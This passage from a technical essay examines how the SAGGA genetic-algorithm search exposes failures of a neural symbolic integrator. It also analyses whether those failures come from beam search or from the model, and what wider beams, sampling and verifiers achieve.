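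## Automated search for failures

A hand-built test finds failures only where its designer thought to look. Welleck and colleagues found others, including the failure on −104, with a program called SAGGA (Symbolic Archive Generation with Genetic Algorithms). SAGGA changes formulas at random, runs the network on the results, and then further changes the formulas the network got wrong.

### Why gradients don't help

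Attacks on image classifiers usually rely on gradients. The gradient shows how slightly brightening each pixel would change the network's error, so an attacker can repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the error.

An attacker can't use gradients to find the integrator's failures because the verdict on each problem is either 0 (solved) or 1 (failed). A beam search and a run of SymPy produce that verdict, and neither has a usable derivative. Even if a coefficient could vary continuously, the verdict would stay at 0 until it jumped to 1, so its slope would give the attacker no direction to follow.

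Formulas also can't change by tiny amounts. No token lies between 8 and 9, and swapping one token for another often breaks the formula.

A genetic algorithm avoids both problems. It needs only a score for each candidate, and it randomly changes the best-scoring candidates to produce the next round. SAGGA changes expression trees instead of token sequences, so each result is still a valid formula.

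### The steps of the search

A run starts with an empty archive and a few seed problems, which by default are 1, x, x + 1 and x² + x + 1. SAGGA then repeats four steps:

1. It makes 1,000 new problems by changing nodes in the trees of the seeds.
2. It runs the network on each new problem with a beam width of 10, has the verifier check the top answer, and computes a score called the fitness.
3. It adds the problems with high enough fitness to the archive. The default threshold is 0.01.
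4. It sorts the candidates into ten clusters of similar problems and picks the fittest members of each cluster, 100 problems in total, as the next seeds.

The run ends when the archive holds 1,000 problems. Each round, or generation, takes about four minutes on a single GPU.

The changes, called mutations, depend on the type of node. SAGGA can turn an internal node into an integer, x, or a different operation (addition, multiplication or exponentiation), or give it an extra argument. It can turn a leaf into an integer, a multiple of x, or a short expression such as 3x², 5/x or 7^x. The integers range from −1,000 to 1,000 by default.

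The clustering uses k-means, which groups points around k centers. Clustering keeps the archive from filling with versions of one failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that methods for finding individual failures tend to converge on a single one, such as the most likely or the most severe.

The verifier checks only the network's top answer, so the archives contain Fail@1 failures. A problem can enter an archive even if the network's second answer is correct.

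### A short run by hand

Suppose SAGGA starts from the single seed 2x + 1, makes six candidates per generation and sorts them into two clusters. A problem that the network fails to solve has a fitness of 1 divided by its number of tokens, and a problem that it solves has a fitness of 0. The verdicts in the run below are invented, although the real network does fail on −33 and −104.

| Change to 2x + 1 | New problem | Tokens | Top answer | Fitness |
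|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sum becomes an integer | −33 | 3 | wrong | 0.33 |
| The whole sum becomes an integer | −104 | 4 | wrong | 0.25 |
| The multiplication becomes a power | 2^x + 1 | 7 | wrong | 0.14 |
| The sum gains a term | 2x + 1 + 119^x | 14 | wrong | 0.07 |
| The 1 becomes 17 | 2x + 17 | 8 | correct | 0 |
| The x becomes 5x² | 10x² + 1 | 11 | correct | 0 |

All four failures are above the threshold and go into the archive. Clustering puts the two constants in one group and the two problems with x in an exponent in the other. SAGGA takes the fittest problem from each group as a seed, which gives −33 and 2^x + 1. Without clustering, the two fittest problems would be −33 and −104, which are both constants.

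In the second generation, SAGGA could turn −33 into 119^x, which the real network also gets wrong. It could turn 2^x + 1 into 119^x + 1 by changing the 2, or into 2^(x²) + 1 by changing the x. The function 2^(x²) has no elementary integral, so the network would be certain to fail on 2^(x²) + 1, and SAGGA would archive it with the others.

### Three fitness functions

The default fitness function is the one in the example,

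F(x) = m(x) / |x|,

where m(x) is the verdict on the network's top answer (1 for a failure) and |x| is the number of tokens in x. Welleck and colleagues chose it because short failures are easy to interpret. With a threshold of 0.01, any failure of fewer than 100 tokens can enter the archive, so the preference for short problems works mainly through the choice of seeds. Problems in the resulting archive averaged 15.4 tokens. In a variant of this run, the fitness was zero unless the problem contained a trigonometric function.

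To look for failures close to a set X of chosen problems, the researchers used

F(x) = m(x) / d(x, X),

where d(x, X) is the distance from x to the nearest member of X. A failure at distance 0.1 scores 10 and one at distance 0.5 scores 2, so the closer one is more likely to become a seed. They used ten random validation problems as both the target set and the first seeds.

The third function favors failures of a target length ℓ:

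F(x) = m(x) / | |x| − ℓ |.

For a target of 40 tokens, a failure with 38 tokens scores 0.5 and one with 10 tokens scores about 0.03. The formula is undefined when the length equals the target, so the program has to handle that case separately. With this function, searches with targets of 10, 20 and 40 tokens produced archives of failures with average lengths close to the targets, at 11.1, 21.4 and 40.6 tokens.

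All three functions give every solved problem a fitness of zero, whether the network solved it easily or nearly got it wrong. Engineers who test physical systems usually prefer a score that also distinguishes among successes. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of how close two aircraft come, which can guide a search towards a collision before it has found one. For the integrator, the number of wrong answers among the top ten could serve this purpose, though this would require more checking.

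The network failed so often that SAGGA did not need such a score. With the default fitness, it collected 1,000 failures in three generations. The other runs with that target took three or four generations. Each of these runs took about 12 to 16 minutes of computing.

### Failures next to solved problems

In two of the runs, SAGGA could only replace leaves with integers from −100 to 100. One run started from nine polynomials and similar functions, such as 2x + 1 and 2/x + 1, and the other from nine trigonometric functions, such as 17·cos(83x). Welleck and colleagues chose some of the coefficients in these seeds because the hand-built tests had already revealed failures with those values. They say this only saved time, since the search could have found the values itself.

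After each run, they clustered the 1,000 failures and looked for similar problems that the network solves. The table pairs some of the failures with these solved problems. The last row comes from a run that used all the mutations.

| Solved | Failed | Correct integral of the failed problem | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −103 | −33 | −33x | −31x − 256 |
| −47 + 2/x − 2/x⁷⁰ | −47 + 2/x − 2/x⁷¹ | −47x + 2·log(x) + 1/(35x⁷⁰) | −47x + 2·log(x) + 2/(35x⁷⁰) |
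| 13·cos(18x) | 13·cos(19x) | (13/19)·sin(19x) | sin(19x) |
| 13·cos(82x) − 59 | 13·cos(83x) − 59 | (13/83)·sin(83x) − 59x | (1/13)·sin(83x) − 59x |
| 30^x | 119^x | 119^x/log(119) | 119^(x−1) |

Most of these answers have the right form and one wrong number. In the second row, the network doubled one coefficient. In the last row, it divided 119^x by 119 instead of by log(119), which is about 4.8.

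The network's errors on constant integrands are stranger. For −33, it returned x² + x − (x + 16)², which simplifies to −31x − 256. With − x in place of + x, the answer would have simplified to −33x − 256, which is correct. The network seems to have made the same sign error on −241, where its answer simplifies to −239x − 14,400. Here 14,400 is 120², and x² − x − (x + 120)² would have been correct.

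Another cluster contained products such as 10·sin(47x)·cos(2x). Its integral is

−(245/2205)·cos(45x) − (225/2205)·cos(49x),

where 2205 is 45 × 49. The network's answer had the right cosines, but its coefficients were 255/2201 and 215/2201. As with 2x⁴² + 22, it put the terms over a common denominator, which it didn't need to do, and got the arithmetic slightly wrong.

In these two runs, replacing leaves with integers can't put x in an exponent or inside a second function, so every problem that SAGGA could reach from the seeds has an elementary integral. The failures are therefore clear evidence of broken rules. The runs also found kinds of failure that the templates had missed, including the constants and the products of sines and cosines.

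The cluster around 119^x is harder to interpret. Welleck and colleagues call it a robustness failure because the network solves 30^x. But the other failures they print from that cluster are 132^x and 136^x, so all three have bases above 100. Integers that large were rare in the training data, and the network may simply have had trouble with them. Testing bases from 30 to 119 would show whether the failures begin near 100.

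By default, SAGGA draws integers uniformly from −1,000 to 1,000, so about 90% of them exceed 100 in absolute value. A run with this range is largely a test of large numbers, even if it starts from a seed as simple as x + 1.

### Problems with no elementary integral

With all the mutations allowed, SAGGA also found failures that Welleck and colleagues call exploits, because solving them needs something the training data never contained. Some have integrals that mathematicians have named but that are not elementary. The integral of 169·sin(4x)/x is 169·Si(4x), where Si is a special function called the sine integral. The network has no symbol for Si. Its answer was

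(169/8)·log(x²) − (169/4)·cos(4x),

whose derivative is 169/(4x) + 169·sin(4x). The network had in effect integrated a sum of two simpler functions instead of the product it was given.

For −100·x^x, the network returned −50x², which is the integral of −100x. Welleck and colleagues know of no formula for the integral of x^x, even with the usual special functions. They list the integral of another function the network failed on, 357^(x^(2^x)) + 2·sin(2x), as using the incomplete gamma function, a special function. But they report in their appendix that Wolfram Alpha found no result for this integral, so the listing seems to be a mistake.

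If no sequence of the network's symbols is a correct answer to a problem, failing it is weak evidence that the network hasn't learned the rules of integration. A perfect integrator with the same vocabulary would fail too. The network has no way to decline such a problem, as Davis had pointed out two years earlier.

Welleck and colleagues draw a different lesson, that the training data determines which functions a sequence model has "built in". This is a fair point about missing functions. Mathematica can integrate 169·sin(4x)/x because its developers included Si, and a network trained with a token for Si might learn to do so too. But adding the token would not help with −104 or 13·cos(83x), whose integrals don't involve Si.

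One of their exploits doesn't fit either description. The function

1/(x⁴⁸·(3x + 2)⁴⁹)

has an elementary integral, as every quotient of polynomials does. The usual methods split it into 97 simple fractions, many with enormous coefficients. Written out, the integral would far exceed the 512-token cap on the training formulas. The network began to write an integer and then repeated the digit 9 without ever finishing. A better model would need a different way of writing the answer, or permission to write a much longer one.

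SAGGA's mutations make unsolvable problems common. It can replace a leaf with a short expression that combines an integer k with x or x² by multiplication, division or exponentiation. If it chooses evenly, one in six of these expressions has the form k^(x²), which has no elementary integral unless k is 0 or 1. Welleck and colleagues don't report what share of the archives is unsolvable, so the 1,000 failures from a run with all the mutations can't count as 1,000 broken rules.

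A tester could ensure that every integrand has an elementary integral by building it from a known solution, as BWD does. SAGGA would then mutate the solution and differentiate it to get the integrand. But the search would inherit BWD's bias towards long problems with short solutions.

### Similar text and similar calculus

The same issue affects the search for failures near validation problems. In that search, Welleck and colleagues measured the distance between formulas with SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers. SciBERT turns each formula into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and two formulas count as close if their embeddings point in nearly the same direction. Welleck and colleagues also used SciBERT embeddings to cluster the finished archives.

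They print nine failures found this way, three for each of three solved problems:

| Solved validation problem | Failures nearby |
|---|---|
| −x² + x + log(4)·tan(x) | the same with tan(17x²), tan(2x²) or tan(63/x²) |
| √(3x + 3) − 2 | √(14 + 62/x) with 4 added or 2 subtracted, and √(−86^(x²) + 62/x) − 40 |
| tan(exp(2))/(18x) | the same with 37x, 2 + 71/x or 2 − 46^x in place of the 2 |

Only two of the nine problems, the ones that contain √(14 + 62/x), clearly have elementary integrals. The Risch algorithm shows that the six tangent problems have none, and the remaining problem, which contains a square root, almost certainly has none either.

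The first row shows how this happens. The integral of tan(x) is −log(cos(x)). Replacing x with 17x² gives −log(cos(17x²)), whose derivative is 34x·tan(17x²), and no constant can cancel the extra factor of x. The derivative of the network's answer had the same extra factor, containing x·tan(17x²) where the problem had tan(17x²).

The third row shows more clearly that two formulas can be close together according to a model of scientific text and still be very different integration problems. In the solved problem, tan(exp(2)) is a constant, so the network only had to integrate a multiple of 1/x. Replacing the 2 with 37x changes one leaf of the tree and leaves the text almost the same, but it turns the constant into a complicated function of x, and the integral is no longer elementary.

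Welleck and colleagues present these nine as robustness failures, but they define robustness in terms of nearby problems that the same rule covers, and no integration rule covers both tan(x) and tan(17x²). Measuring the distance between problems by their solutions would avoid this mismatch. For example, the integrals of 13·cos(82x) and 13·cos(83x) differ in two numbers, while tan(17x²) has no elementary integral to compare with that of tan(x).

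The fitness function also constrained distance less than its formula suggests. The distance between two embeddings is based on their directions and can't exceed 2, so every failure scores at least 0.5, far above the threshold of 0.01. If SAGGA archives everything above the threshold, as its pseudocode suggests, it would have kept every failure regardless of distance and used closeness only to choose seeds. The failures probably stayed fairly close to the original problems because the run lasted only three generations. Each printed failure could be produced by making at most three changes to its original problem.

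### Faster growth for longer targets

For the three runs with a target length, Welleck and colleagues used 50 seeds, generations of 300 and a fitness threshold of 0.05, and let the archive grow to 5,000 failures. The fourth column below is calculated from these settings. The number of terms in a problem is one more than its number of plus signs.

| Target length | Average length found | Generations needed | Candidates archived, approx. | Problems with only one term |
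|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 11.1 | 61 | 27% | 91.3% |
| 20 tokens | 21.4 | 27 | 62% | 58.0% |
| 40 tokens | 40.6 | 26 | 64% | 13.5% |

They conclude that failures are easier to find among longer problems. Increasing the length from 10 to 20 tokens did more than halve the number of generations the search needed, but increasing it from 20 to 40 saved only one. The search would have needed 17 generations even if every candidate had failed, so the count could still have fallen somewhat.

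All three targets are well within the range of lengths in the training data, where BWD problems average 70 tokens, so unfamiliar length is not the reason. Longer problems have more parts that can cause a failure. A constant like −104 takes four tokens, so a 10-token problem has room for at most two of that size. Longer problems also contain more sums, which the network often gets wrong even when it can integrate each term. Each added part also gives SAGGA another chance to introduce something with no elementary integral.

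Part of the difference may come from the threshold. A fitness above 0.05 means a length less than 20 tokens from the target. For a target of 10, this allows lengths from 1 to 29. For targets of 20 and 40, it allows 1 to 39 and 21 to 59, ranges about a third wider. Duplicates may also contribute, because the archive keeps only one copy of each problem and a search among short formulas is more likely to produce repeats.

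### Why an archive has no failure rate

SAGGA's archives contain only failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often a network fails. If one network failed on 2% of a tester's problems and another on 40%, SAGGA could still build an archive of 1,000 failures for each, and the two archives would not show which network was better.

Corso and colleagues distinguish between falsification, which means finding an input that makes a system fail, and estimating the probability of failure. The second task needs a probability p(x) for every possible input x:

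P(failure) = sum of p(x)·m(x) over all x.

Engineers can estimate p(x) for an aircraft from data on weather and traffic, but for integration someone would have to decide how likely each formula is. Lample and Charton's generators provide one such distribution and the templates provide others, so tests that use them yield failure rates. SAGGA has no fixed distribution, because its candidates depend on which earlier problems the network failed.

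In the default run, SAGGA archived at least a third of its candidates as failures, while the network's top answer is wrong on only 1.6% of problems of the usual size. The share of candidates that fail is therefore not a substitute for the network's error rate on ordinary problems. The large integers, the unsolvable problems and the selection of failures as seeds all contribute to the gap, in unknown proportions. Welleck and colleagues compare several mutation and fitness settings, but they don't compare SAGGA with random mutation alone, so even how much the selection contributes is unclear.

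For the same system, the share of candidates that expose a failure can change with how the search chooses them. *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026) searched for failures in systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. On one such system, which solves Sudoku puzzles from images, 14.1% of candidates exposed a failure when the search used fixed weights for its guidance signals, and 16.6% did when it adapted the weights.

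Statistical methods can sometimes be used to estimate what a test has missed. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) compares testing to an ecologist's count of species, with each kind of program behavior as a species. If f₁ kinds of behavior have appeared exactly once in n tests, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is about f₁/n. With 1,000 random problems and 12 kinds of failure seen only once, the estimate would be 1.2%.

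This formula assumes that each test is an independent draw. *STADS* (2018), which introduced the framework, warns that searches guided by earlier results bias such estimates. In its example, the bias shrank over a run that lasted days, but SAGGA stopped after a few generations, so the formula would be unreliable for SAGGA's clusters.

Böhme also points out that any such guarantee covers only the failures that the test can recognize. SAGGA counts a SymPy timeout as a solved problem, so it never archives a problem on which the check timed out. If SymPy misses a simplification and rejects a correct answer, SAGGA counts the problem as a failure and may use it as a seed for similar problems. The search can therefore make these false failures more common than they would be in a random test.

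What a search can measure is the effort it takes to find a failure. *Generative Adversarial Loops* (2026), which uses AI agents to find weaknesses in algorithms, calls this a cost certificate and grants that it doesn't establish robustness in general. For the neural sequence integrator, the cost was very low, since a workstation GPU produced 1,000 failures in about a quarter of an hour. If a later network held out for a week against the same search, that would be real progress, although a different search might still break it quickly. (Some later systems train a language model to write the problems, with a verifier to mark the answers.)

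An archive is also a poor test for comparing networks. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed the questions that were easy for a chosen model from four language datasets. They did this with each of 18 models and tested all 18 on the remaining questions each time. Scores fell for most models, but the ranking depended on which model was used for filtering, and models built on the same pretrained network as that one did especially badly. SAGGA's archives contain only problems that the 2019 network failed, so they would probably put that network at a similar disadvantage against any newer one.

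The two kinds of test work best in sequence, with a search to find a family of failures and then a random or complete sample to measure how common they are. SAGGA found that the network fails on some constants, but Welleck and colleagues report no failure rate for constants. At SAGGA's speed, testing the network on all 201 integers from −100 to 100 would take less than a minute.

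## Whether the model or the search is at fault

Every failure described so far came from a network combined with beam search. The network assigns probabilities to tokens, and beam search uses them to build a short list of answers. The network might give the correct answer the highest probability, while beam search drops that answer's first few tokens too early and never reaches it. In that case a better search would fix the failure, and the network might have learned the rules of integration quite well. Welleck and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing the probabilities of right and wrong answers.

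### Search errors and model errors

A failure is a search error if a correct answer has a much higher probability than the answers beam search returned, and a model error if the network gives a wrong answer a much higher probability than a correct one. Suppose the problem is to integrate cos(3x) and the search returns only sin(3x), which is wrong. The probabilities below are invented.

| Case | sin(3x), wrong | sin(3x)/3, correct | (1/3)·sin(3x), correct |
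|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Case A is a search error, which greedy decoding could make if sin were the most probable first token. Case B is a model error, so even a perfect search would return the same wrong answer.

Case C is harder to classify. The wrong answer is more probable than either correct one, so a search that always found the most probable answer would still fail. But the two correct forms together have a probability of 0.55, so looking at only one of them would underestimate the probability the network assigns to correct answers.

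Search errors are common in machine translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, measured them with an exact search, which always finds the most probable output. Because every extra token lowers a sequence's probability, once a partial translation is less probable than a complete one already found, the search can discard it and all its continuations.

On 2,169 English sentences to be put into German, beam search with a width of 10 missed the most probable translation 57.7% of the time. A width of 100 only reduced this to 53.6%. Yet finding the most probable translation made the results far worse. For 51.8% of the sentences it was an empty string, and the score for word overlap with a human translation fell from 30.3 to 2.1. The search errors had been hiding model errors. (Translation researchers use a slightly different definition. *Neural Machine Translation*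 (2019), a survey, counts any failure to find the highest-scoring output as a search error, even if that output is bad.)

Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, found that search errors are frequent in ambiguous tasks such as translation, where one input has many good outputs, but not in grammar correction, which is less ambiguous. Integration could resemble grammar correction, because all the integrals of a function differ only by a constant, or translation, because each integral can be written in many ways.

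### The probabilities of 500 candidates

For their main test, Welleck and colleagues returned to the simple functions with coefficients from 1 to 100. These problems are short and cause few SymPy timeouts, so it was practical to widen the beam to 500 and check every candidate. They report the mean probabilities for the exponential family, k₁·exp(k₂x):

| Mean probability | No correct answer among the 500 | A correct answer among the 500 |
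|---|---|---|
| Most probable candidate | 0.939 | 0.916 |
| 500th candidate | 0.0000039 | 0.0000035 |
| All 500 together | 0.994 | 0.993 |

The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, so in the failures, the sequences outside the candidate list had a combined probability of about 0.006 on average. The top candidate, which was wrong, had about 166 times as much. A better search could still find a correct answer among those sequences, but only one to which the network assigns a very low probability.

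This result doesn't depend on how the correct answer is written. None of the 500 candidates passed the verifier, so all the correct forms, except any that SymPy wrongly rejected, together share at most the remaining 0.006 of the probability. For the typical failure, this rules out case C, where several correct forms share a large probability.

The averages also show that beam search usually found the most probable sequence. A candidate with a probability above 0.5 must be the most probable, because all the other sequences together have less than 0.5. Since the top candidates had a mean probability of 0.939, at most about 12% of them can have had a probability of 0.5 or less. So in at least about 88% of these failures, an exact search would have ranked the same wrong answer first.

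Lample and Charton's beam search ranks candidates by log-probability divided by length. This could in principle move a longer, less probable answer to the top, but it makes little difference here. If the top candidate has a probability of 0.94, any other sequence has at most 0.06 and would have to be at least about 45 times as long to score higher.

Welleck and colleagues describe the network as "confidently incorrect". Its top candidate had about the same mean probability whether or not a correct answer was on the list, so a high probability doesn't indicate that an answer is right. The second column presumably includes the many problems on which the top candidate was correct, so it doesn't directly give the mean probability of wrong top candidates on problems that the wider beam solved. But that probability must also have been high. On the exponential problems, the top candidate was wrong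 roughly 30% of the time, and 500 candidates left about 3% unsolved. Even if every correct top candidate had a probability of 1, the wrong ones would have to average about 0.70 to produce the column's mean. Welleck and colleagues also plot the probabilities of the correct candidates, many of which are tiny.

The evidence is strong for this family of problems but narrow. If the test covered all 1,000 coefficient pairs, the first column is an average over only about 30 problems. The paper also reports no such probabilities for sums. A sum of powers has a longer answer, so the probability can be spread over more alternatives, and search errors could be more common there. The tester already knows a correct answer to each sum and could easily check this by computing the probability the network assigns to it.

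### Reference answers to ordinary problems

Welleck and colleagues ran a check of that kind on failures from the FWD validation set, where the reference answer to each problem is the integral that SymPy found. They compared the network's score for the reference answer with its scores for the candidates that beam search returned.

When the top candidate was wrong, the reference answer scored below it 91.6% of the time. When all ten candidates were wrong, the reference answer scored below the tenth 65.2% of the time. In these cases, even a perfect search for one or ten answers would not have returned the reference answer.

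The possible search errors deserve more attention than they got. In 8.4% of the top-answer failures, the model scored the reference answer at least as high as the wrong answer that beam search ranked first, which suggests a search error. With ten candidates, the share rises to 34.8%. Some of these might still fail with a perfect search, because other sequences that beam search missed could fill the ten places. Still, counting only the reference answer, up to about a third of the ten-candidate failures could be search errors. The network fails on 4.4% of ordinary FWD problems with ten candidates, so these errors could affect up to about 1.5% of those problems.

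The test also scores only one of many correct answers, the reference, so the 91.6% and 65.2% are less conclusive than they look. A low score shows that the network assigns a low probability to that particular sequence of tokens, but another correct form might score higher and still be missing from the list.

A network can give correct answers different scores depending on the form they are written in. For the differential equation whose ten candidates were all correct, Lample and Charton report scores (log-probability divided by length) from −0.047 to −0.232. If one of the lower-scoring candidates had been the reference, its low score would not have meant that the network rated every correct answer badly.

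This probably doesn't overturn the result. Training raises the probability of the form recorded in the dataset, and the FWD references are in the SymPy style that the network saw millions of times, so they should usually be among the more probable correct forms. If any of the ten candidates had passed the verifier, the problem would not have counted as a ten-candidate failure, so only correct forms that beam search missed could change the 65.2%.

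A better test would score many equivalent forms of each reference answer, such as its expanded and factored forms. An exact search like Stahlberg and Byrne's would be better still, at least if it searched for the ten most probable sequences instead of just one. The integrator's small vocabulary should make this search easier than it was for the translation systems, which chose among some 32,000 word pieces at every step, but the long answers in the FWD data would make it harder.

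### What more candidates buy

A user with a verifier may not care which candidate is correct, provided that one of them is. For simple functions, a very wide beam removes nearly all the failures. The rates at 500 candidates run from 0.1% for cosines to 3.7% for tangents:

| Problem | Fail@1 | Fail@50 | Fail@500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁·cos(k₂x) | 28.2% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| k₁·exp(k₂x) | 30.3% | 15.4% | about 3% |
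| k₁·tan(k₂x) | 24.2% | 13.9% | 3.7% |

The network's 500 candidates include the right coefficient far more often than 500 random guesses would. The integral of k₁·cos(k₂x) needs the coefficient k₁/k₂, and two whole numbers from 1 to 100 can form about 6,100 different fractions. A list of 500 random ones would contain the right fraction about 8% of the time, while the network's list contained it 99.9% of the time. Its low-ranked candidates therefore carry a good deal of information about the answer, even though the network gives them almost no probability.

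Wider beams helped much less with sums of powers such as x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴, where 50 candidates still left 70.8% to 91.3% of the problems unsolved, depending on the number of terms. Welleck and colleagues didn't try 500 candidates on the sums, and they say large budgets quickly become impractical because of the time needed for checking.

The times below are for all 3,000 sums of powers. Checking k candidates for each of N problems, with a time limit of t seconds per check, takes at most N·k·t seconds. For 50 candidates and a one-second limit, the maximum is 3,000 × 50 × 1 = 150,000 seconds, or 41.7 hours.

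| Candidates per problem | Measured time | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 hours | 0.83 hours |
| 10 | 0.46 hours | 8.33 hours |
| 50 | 2.25 hours | 41.67 hours |

The measured times are much lower because most checks finished well within a second and the program stopped at the first candidate that passed. With 50 candidates, checking took 2.7 seconds per problem on average. That is manageable for someone with a single integral to solve but a burden for a researcher with thousands of them, and with 500 candidates the worst case would be about 17 days.

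Checking more candidates also gained little for the time it took. Going from one candidate to 50 solved 359 more of the 3,000 sums and took 2.16 more hours, or about 22 seconds per additional solution. These figures make the method look better than it is, because a check that timed out counted as a success, and someone who wants a verified integral can't use an answer whose check never finished.

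Random sampling can also produce more candidates. It draws each token at random according to the network's probabilities, so repeated runs can give different answers. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draws favor the most probable tokens. Welleck and colleagues drew 500 samples per exponential problem at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and beam search did better than sampling at all three. They attribute this to duplicates, noting that 500 samples contained only 14 different sequences.

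That is what we would expect from the measured probabilities. If one answer has a probability of 0.94, about 470 of 500 samples at a temperature of 1.0 will be copies of it. An answer as probable as the 500th candidate would turn up about once in 250,000 samples. Beam search never returns the same sequence twice, so it reaches such answers much sooner.

Sampling works better when a model spreads its probability more widely. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that 10,000 samples from language models were enough to find correct answers to many math problems that the models rarely got right.

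### When a wrong candidate costs only time

The case for search-and-verify is that a wrong candidate does no harm if a program can reject it. On this view, it doesn't matter that the network ranks sin(83x)/17 first when integrating 17·cos(83x), because the user never sees that answer and loses only the fraction of a second needed to check it. Lample and Charton scored their network on this basis and concluded that mathematical software might benefit from neural components, with a symbolic program still checking which answers are valid. This division of labor is sensible for tasks where answers are hard to find but easy to check.

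The argument depends on a verifier that doesn't accept wrong answers, for reasons Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) explain in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Suppose a sampled answer to a problem has a 2% chance of being correct and passing the check, and a 1% chance of being wrong and passing anyway. Someone who samples until an answer passes will end up with a correct one two times out of three. More computing time makes it more likely that some answer passes, but it can't raise the two-in-three chance that a passing answer is correct.

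Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on programming tasks, using a limited set of tests as the verifier and a much larger set to check which programs were correct. Weaker models produced a higher share of wrong programs that passed the limited tests. For some models, this share was so high that even unlimited attempts could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computing time.

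Symbolic integration avoids most of this problem because SymPy's check seldom accepts a wrong integral. Its more common mistake, rejecting a correct one, is less harmful. Stroebl and colleagues point out that a user can then generate more candidates until the verifier accepts one. The network often writes the same answer in different forms, which helps because SymPy may simplify one form after failing on another. A numerical check with a loose tolerance offers less protection against wrong integrals.

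Even a perfect verifier can only select from the candidates it receives. Checking candidates works well for 17·cos(83x), where a correct answer is nearly always in the top 500, but badly for sums of powers, where most lists of 50 contain no correct answer. If a problem has no elementary integral, the search runs to the end without finding one.

Searching over the individual steps of a solution can reduce the computation needed, as in the step-by-step system of Ünsal and colleagues. Their network proposed five candidates for each step, and these included the correct one for more than 99% of the steps in their test set. On problems it solved, the system explored an average of 12.9 intermediate expressions, compared with 25.6 for SymPy's own step-by-step integrator. It solved 87.3% of the test problems within 10 seconds each, while SymPy solved 83.3% within 120 seconds. A wrong step still takes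 time, but the program can abandon it before completing an answer.

A user who only wants integrals can reasonably settle for a wider beam, but the higher score can mislead about what the network has learned. Sato and Sato (2025), in *Can Test-time Computation Mitigate Reproduction Bias in Neural Symbolic Regression?*, found a clear example in a related task, where a transformer reads numerical data and writes a formula that fits it. They tested it on data from formulas whose structure was absent from its training set. With a beam width of 5, over 97% of the formulas it wrote had a structure copied from the training set. With a beam width of 150, its formulas fitted the data better, but most still had copied structures.

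## Explanations of the failures and the experiments that test them

A better search would not fix most of the failures on simple functions, so the cause must lie mainly in what the network learned. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and some have retrained networks with different data, number formats or architectures. Few of these experiments change one thing at a time, and even fewer test the retrained network on problems that did not come from the generator used for the training data.

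### The proposed causes

Welleck and colleagues end their paper with two ideas they call speculations. One is that random generators sample each type of problem too thinly. With whole-number coefficients from 1 to 100, the family k₁·cos(k₂x) alone has 10,000 members, and a training set that must also cover every other kind of formula may contain only a few of them. A test set from the same generator has the same gaps, so it can't reveal them.

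The other idea is that many rules fit the same training data, and training doesn't necessarily lead to the simplest one. Suppose every fraction in a training set had a numerator and a denominator below 10. A network could learn to reduce any fraction to lowest terms, or it could memorize the 81 possible pairs. Either approach would get a perfect score on a test with numbers below 10, but only the first would work for 34/78. The two ideas are related because a sparser sample rules out fewer wrong rules.

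A third explanation, which they call a hypothesis, concerns the form of the answers. To integrate a constant, the network only has to copy it and write x after it. For three constants that it got wrong, it instead wrote something much longer:

| Problem | Network's answer | Simplified | Change that would make it correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| −33 | x² + x − (x + 16)² | −31x − 256 | 17 instead of 16 |
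| −104 | x² + 2x − (x + 25)² | −48x − 625 | 53 instead of 25 |
| −136 | x² − x(x + 130) + 2x | −128x | 138 instead of 130 |

Welleck and colleagues suggest that the difference between the long answer and the short rule makes the rule hard to follow. The last column supports this explanation, because each long form requires arithmetic where the short rule requires only copying. For −104, the network's form of the integral required adding 2 to 104 and halving the result.

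BWD may be the source of these forms. If it generates x² + x − (x + 16)² as a solution, the derivative simplifies to −31, and the training set then pairs that constant with an unnecessarily long integral. Searching the training data for such pairs would show whether BWD produces them. Retraining the network with every solution in its shortest form would test whether the length of the answers causes the errors. Welleck and colleagues used only the released network and did not retrain it.

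They are more definite about division, and conclude from the failure rates that the network has not fully learned it. This conclusion describes the errors more than it explains them, because most of the fractions in those tests were already in lowest terms and needed no calculation.

Kubota and colleagues proposed the remaining explanation, that prefix notation causes failures by separating symbols that belong together. Their eight-model system pooled the answers of networks with different input formats.

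Welleck and colleagues suspect that a network needs a built-in preference for rules that generalise. They say this preference could come from the training data, the architecture or the learning algorithm, and later experiments have tried all three.

### Changing only the training distribution

The clearest evidence about training data comes from matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Charton (2021), in *Linear algebra with transformers*, trained transformers much like the neural sequence integrator, which he had helped to build, to do matrix calculations. In one task, the network reads a symmetric matrix M and writes its eigenvalues, the numbers λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies

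M·v = λ·v.

For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has eigenvalues 3 and 1. In these tests, an answer counted as correct if its errors added up to less than 2% of the total size of the true eigenvalues.

Charton's standard training matrices were random symmetric matrices, of a type called Wigner matrices, with entries drawn uniformly between −10 and 10. The network found the eigenvalues of nearly all new matrices generated the same way, but it had not learned one of the simplest rules about eigenvalues: multiplying a matrix by k multiplies its eigenvalues by k, just as multiplying a function by k multiplies its integral by k. When the typical size of the entries was 1.1 times that in training, accuracy fell to 26%, and at 1.3 times it fell to 2%.

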